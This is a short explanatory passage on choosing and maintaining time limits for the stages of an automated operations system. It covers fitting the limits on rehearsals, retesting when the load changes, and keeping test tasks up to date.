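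The engineers should choose new limits using half of the rehearsals and score them on the other half, because limits that fit one set of incidents may do worse on the next. For some stages, they can also set a minimum for the limit. Where a limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised it to at least about 1.5 times what a known correct solution needed. A rollback at the shop usually takes 35 seconds, so by this rule it needs a limit of at least 53 seconds, and the current 60 is enough.

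A limit that works now can become wrong when the load changes. *TFix+* (2021) attributes a five-hour outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database service in 2015 to a badly chosen timeout when the workload grew unexpectedly. The shop should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or the size of the system. The rehearsals need updating too. In the coding tests that Buchanan and colleagues examined, 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair within months of release, 12 of them because outside software or web content had changed. If the shop's database doubles in size but its test copy stays the same, the log search will look faster in rehearsals than it is.
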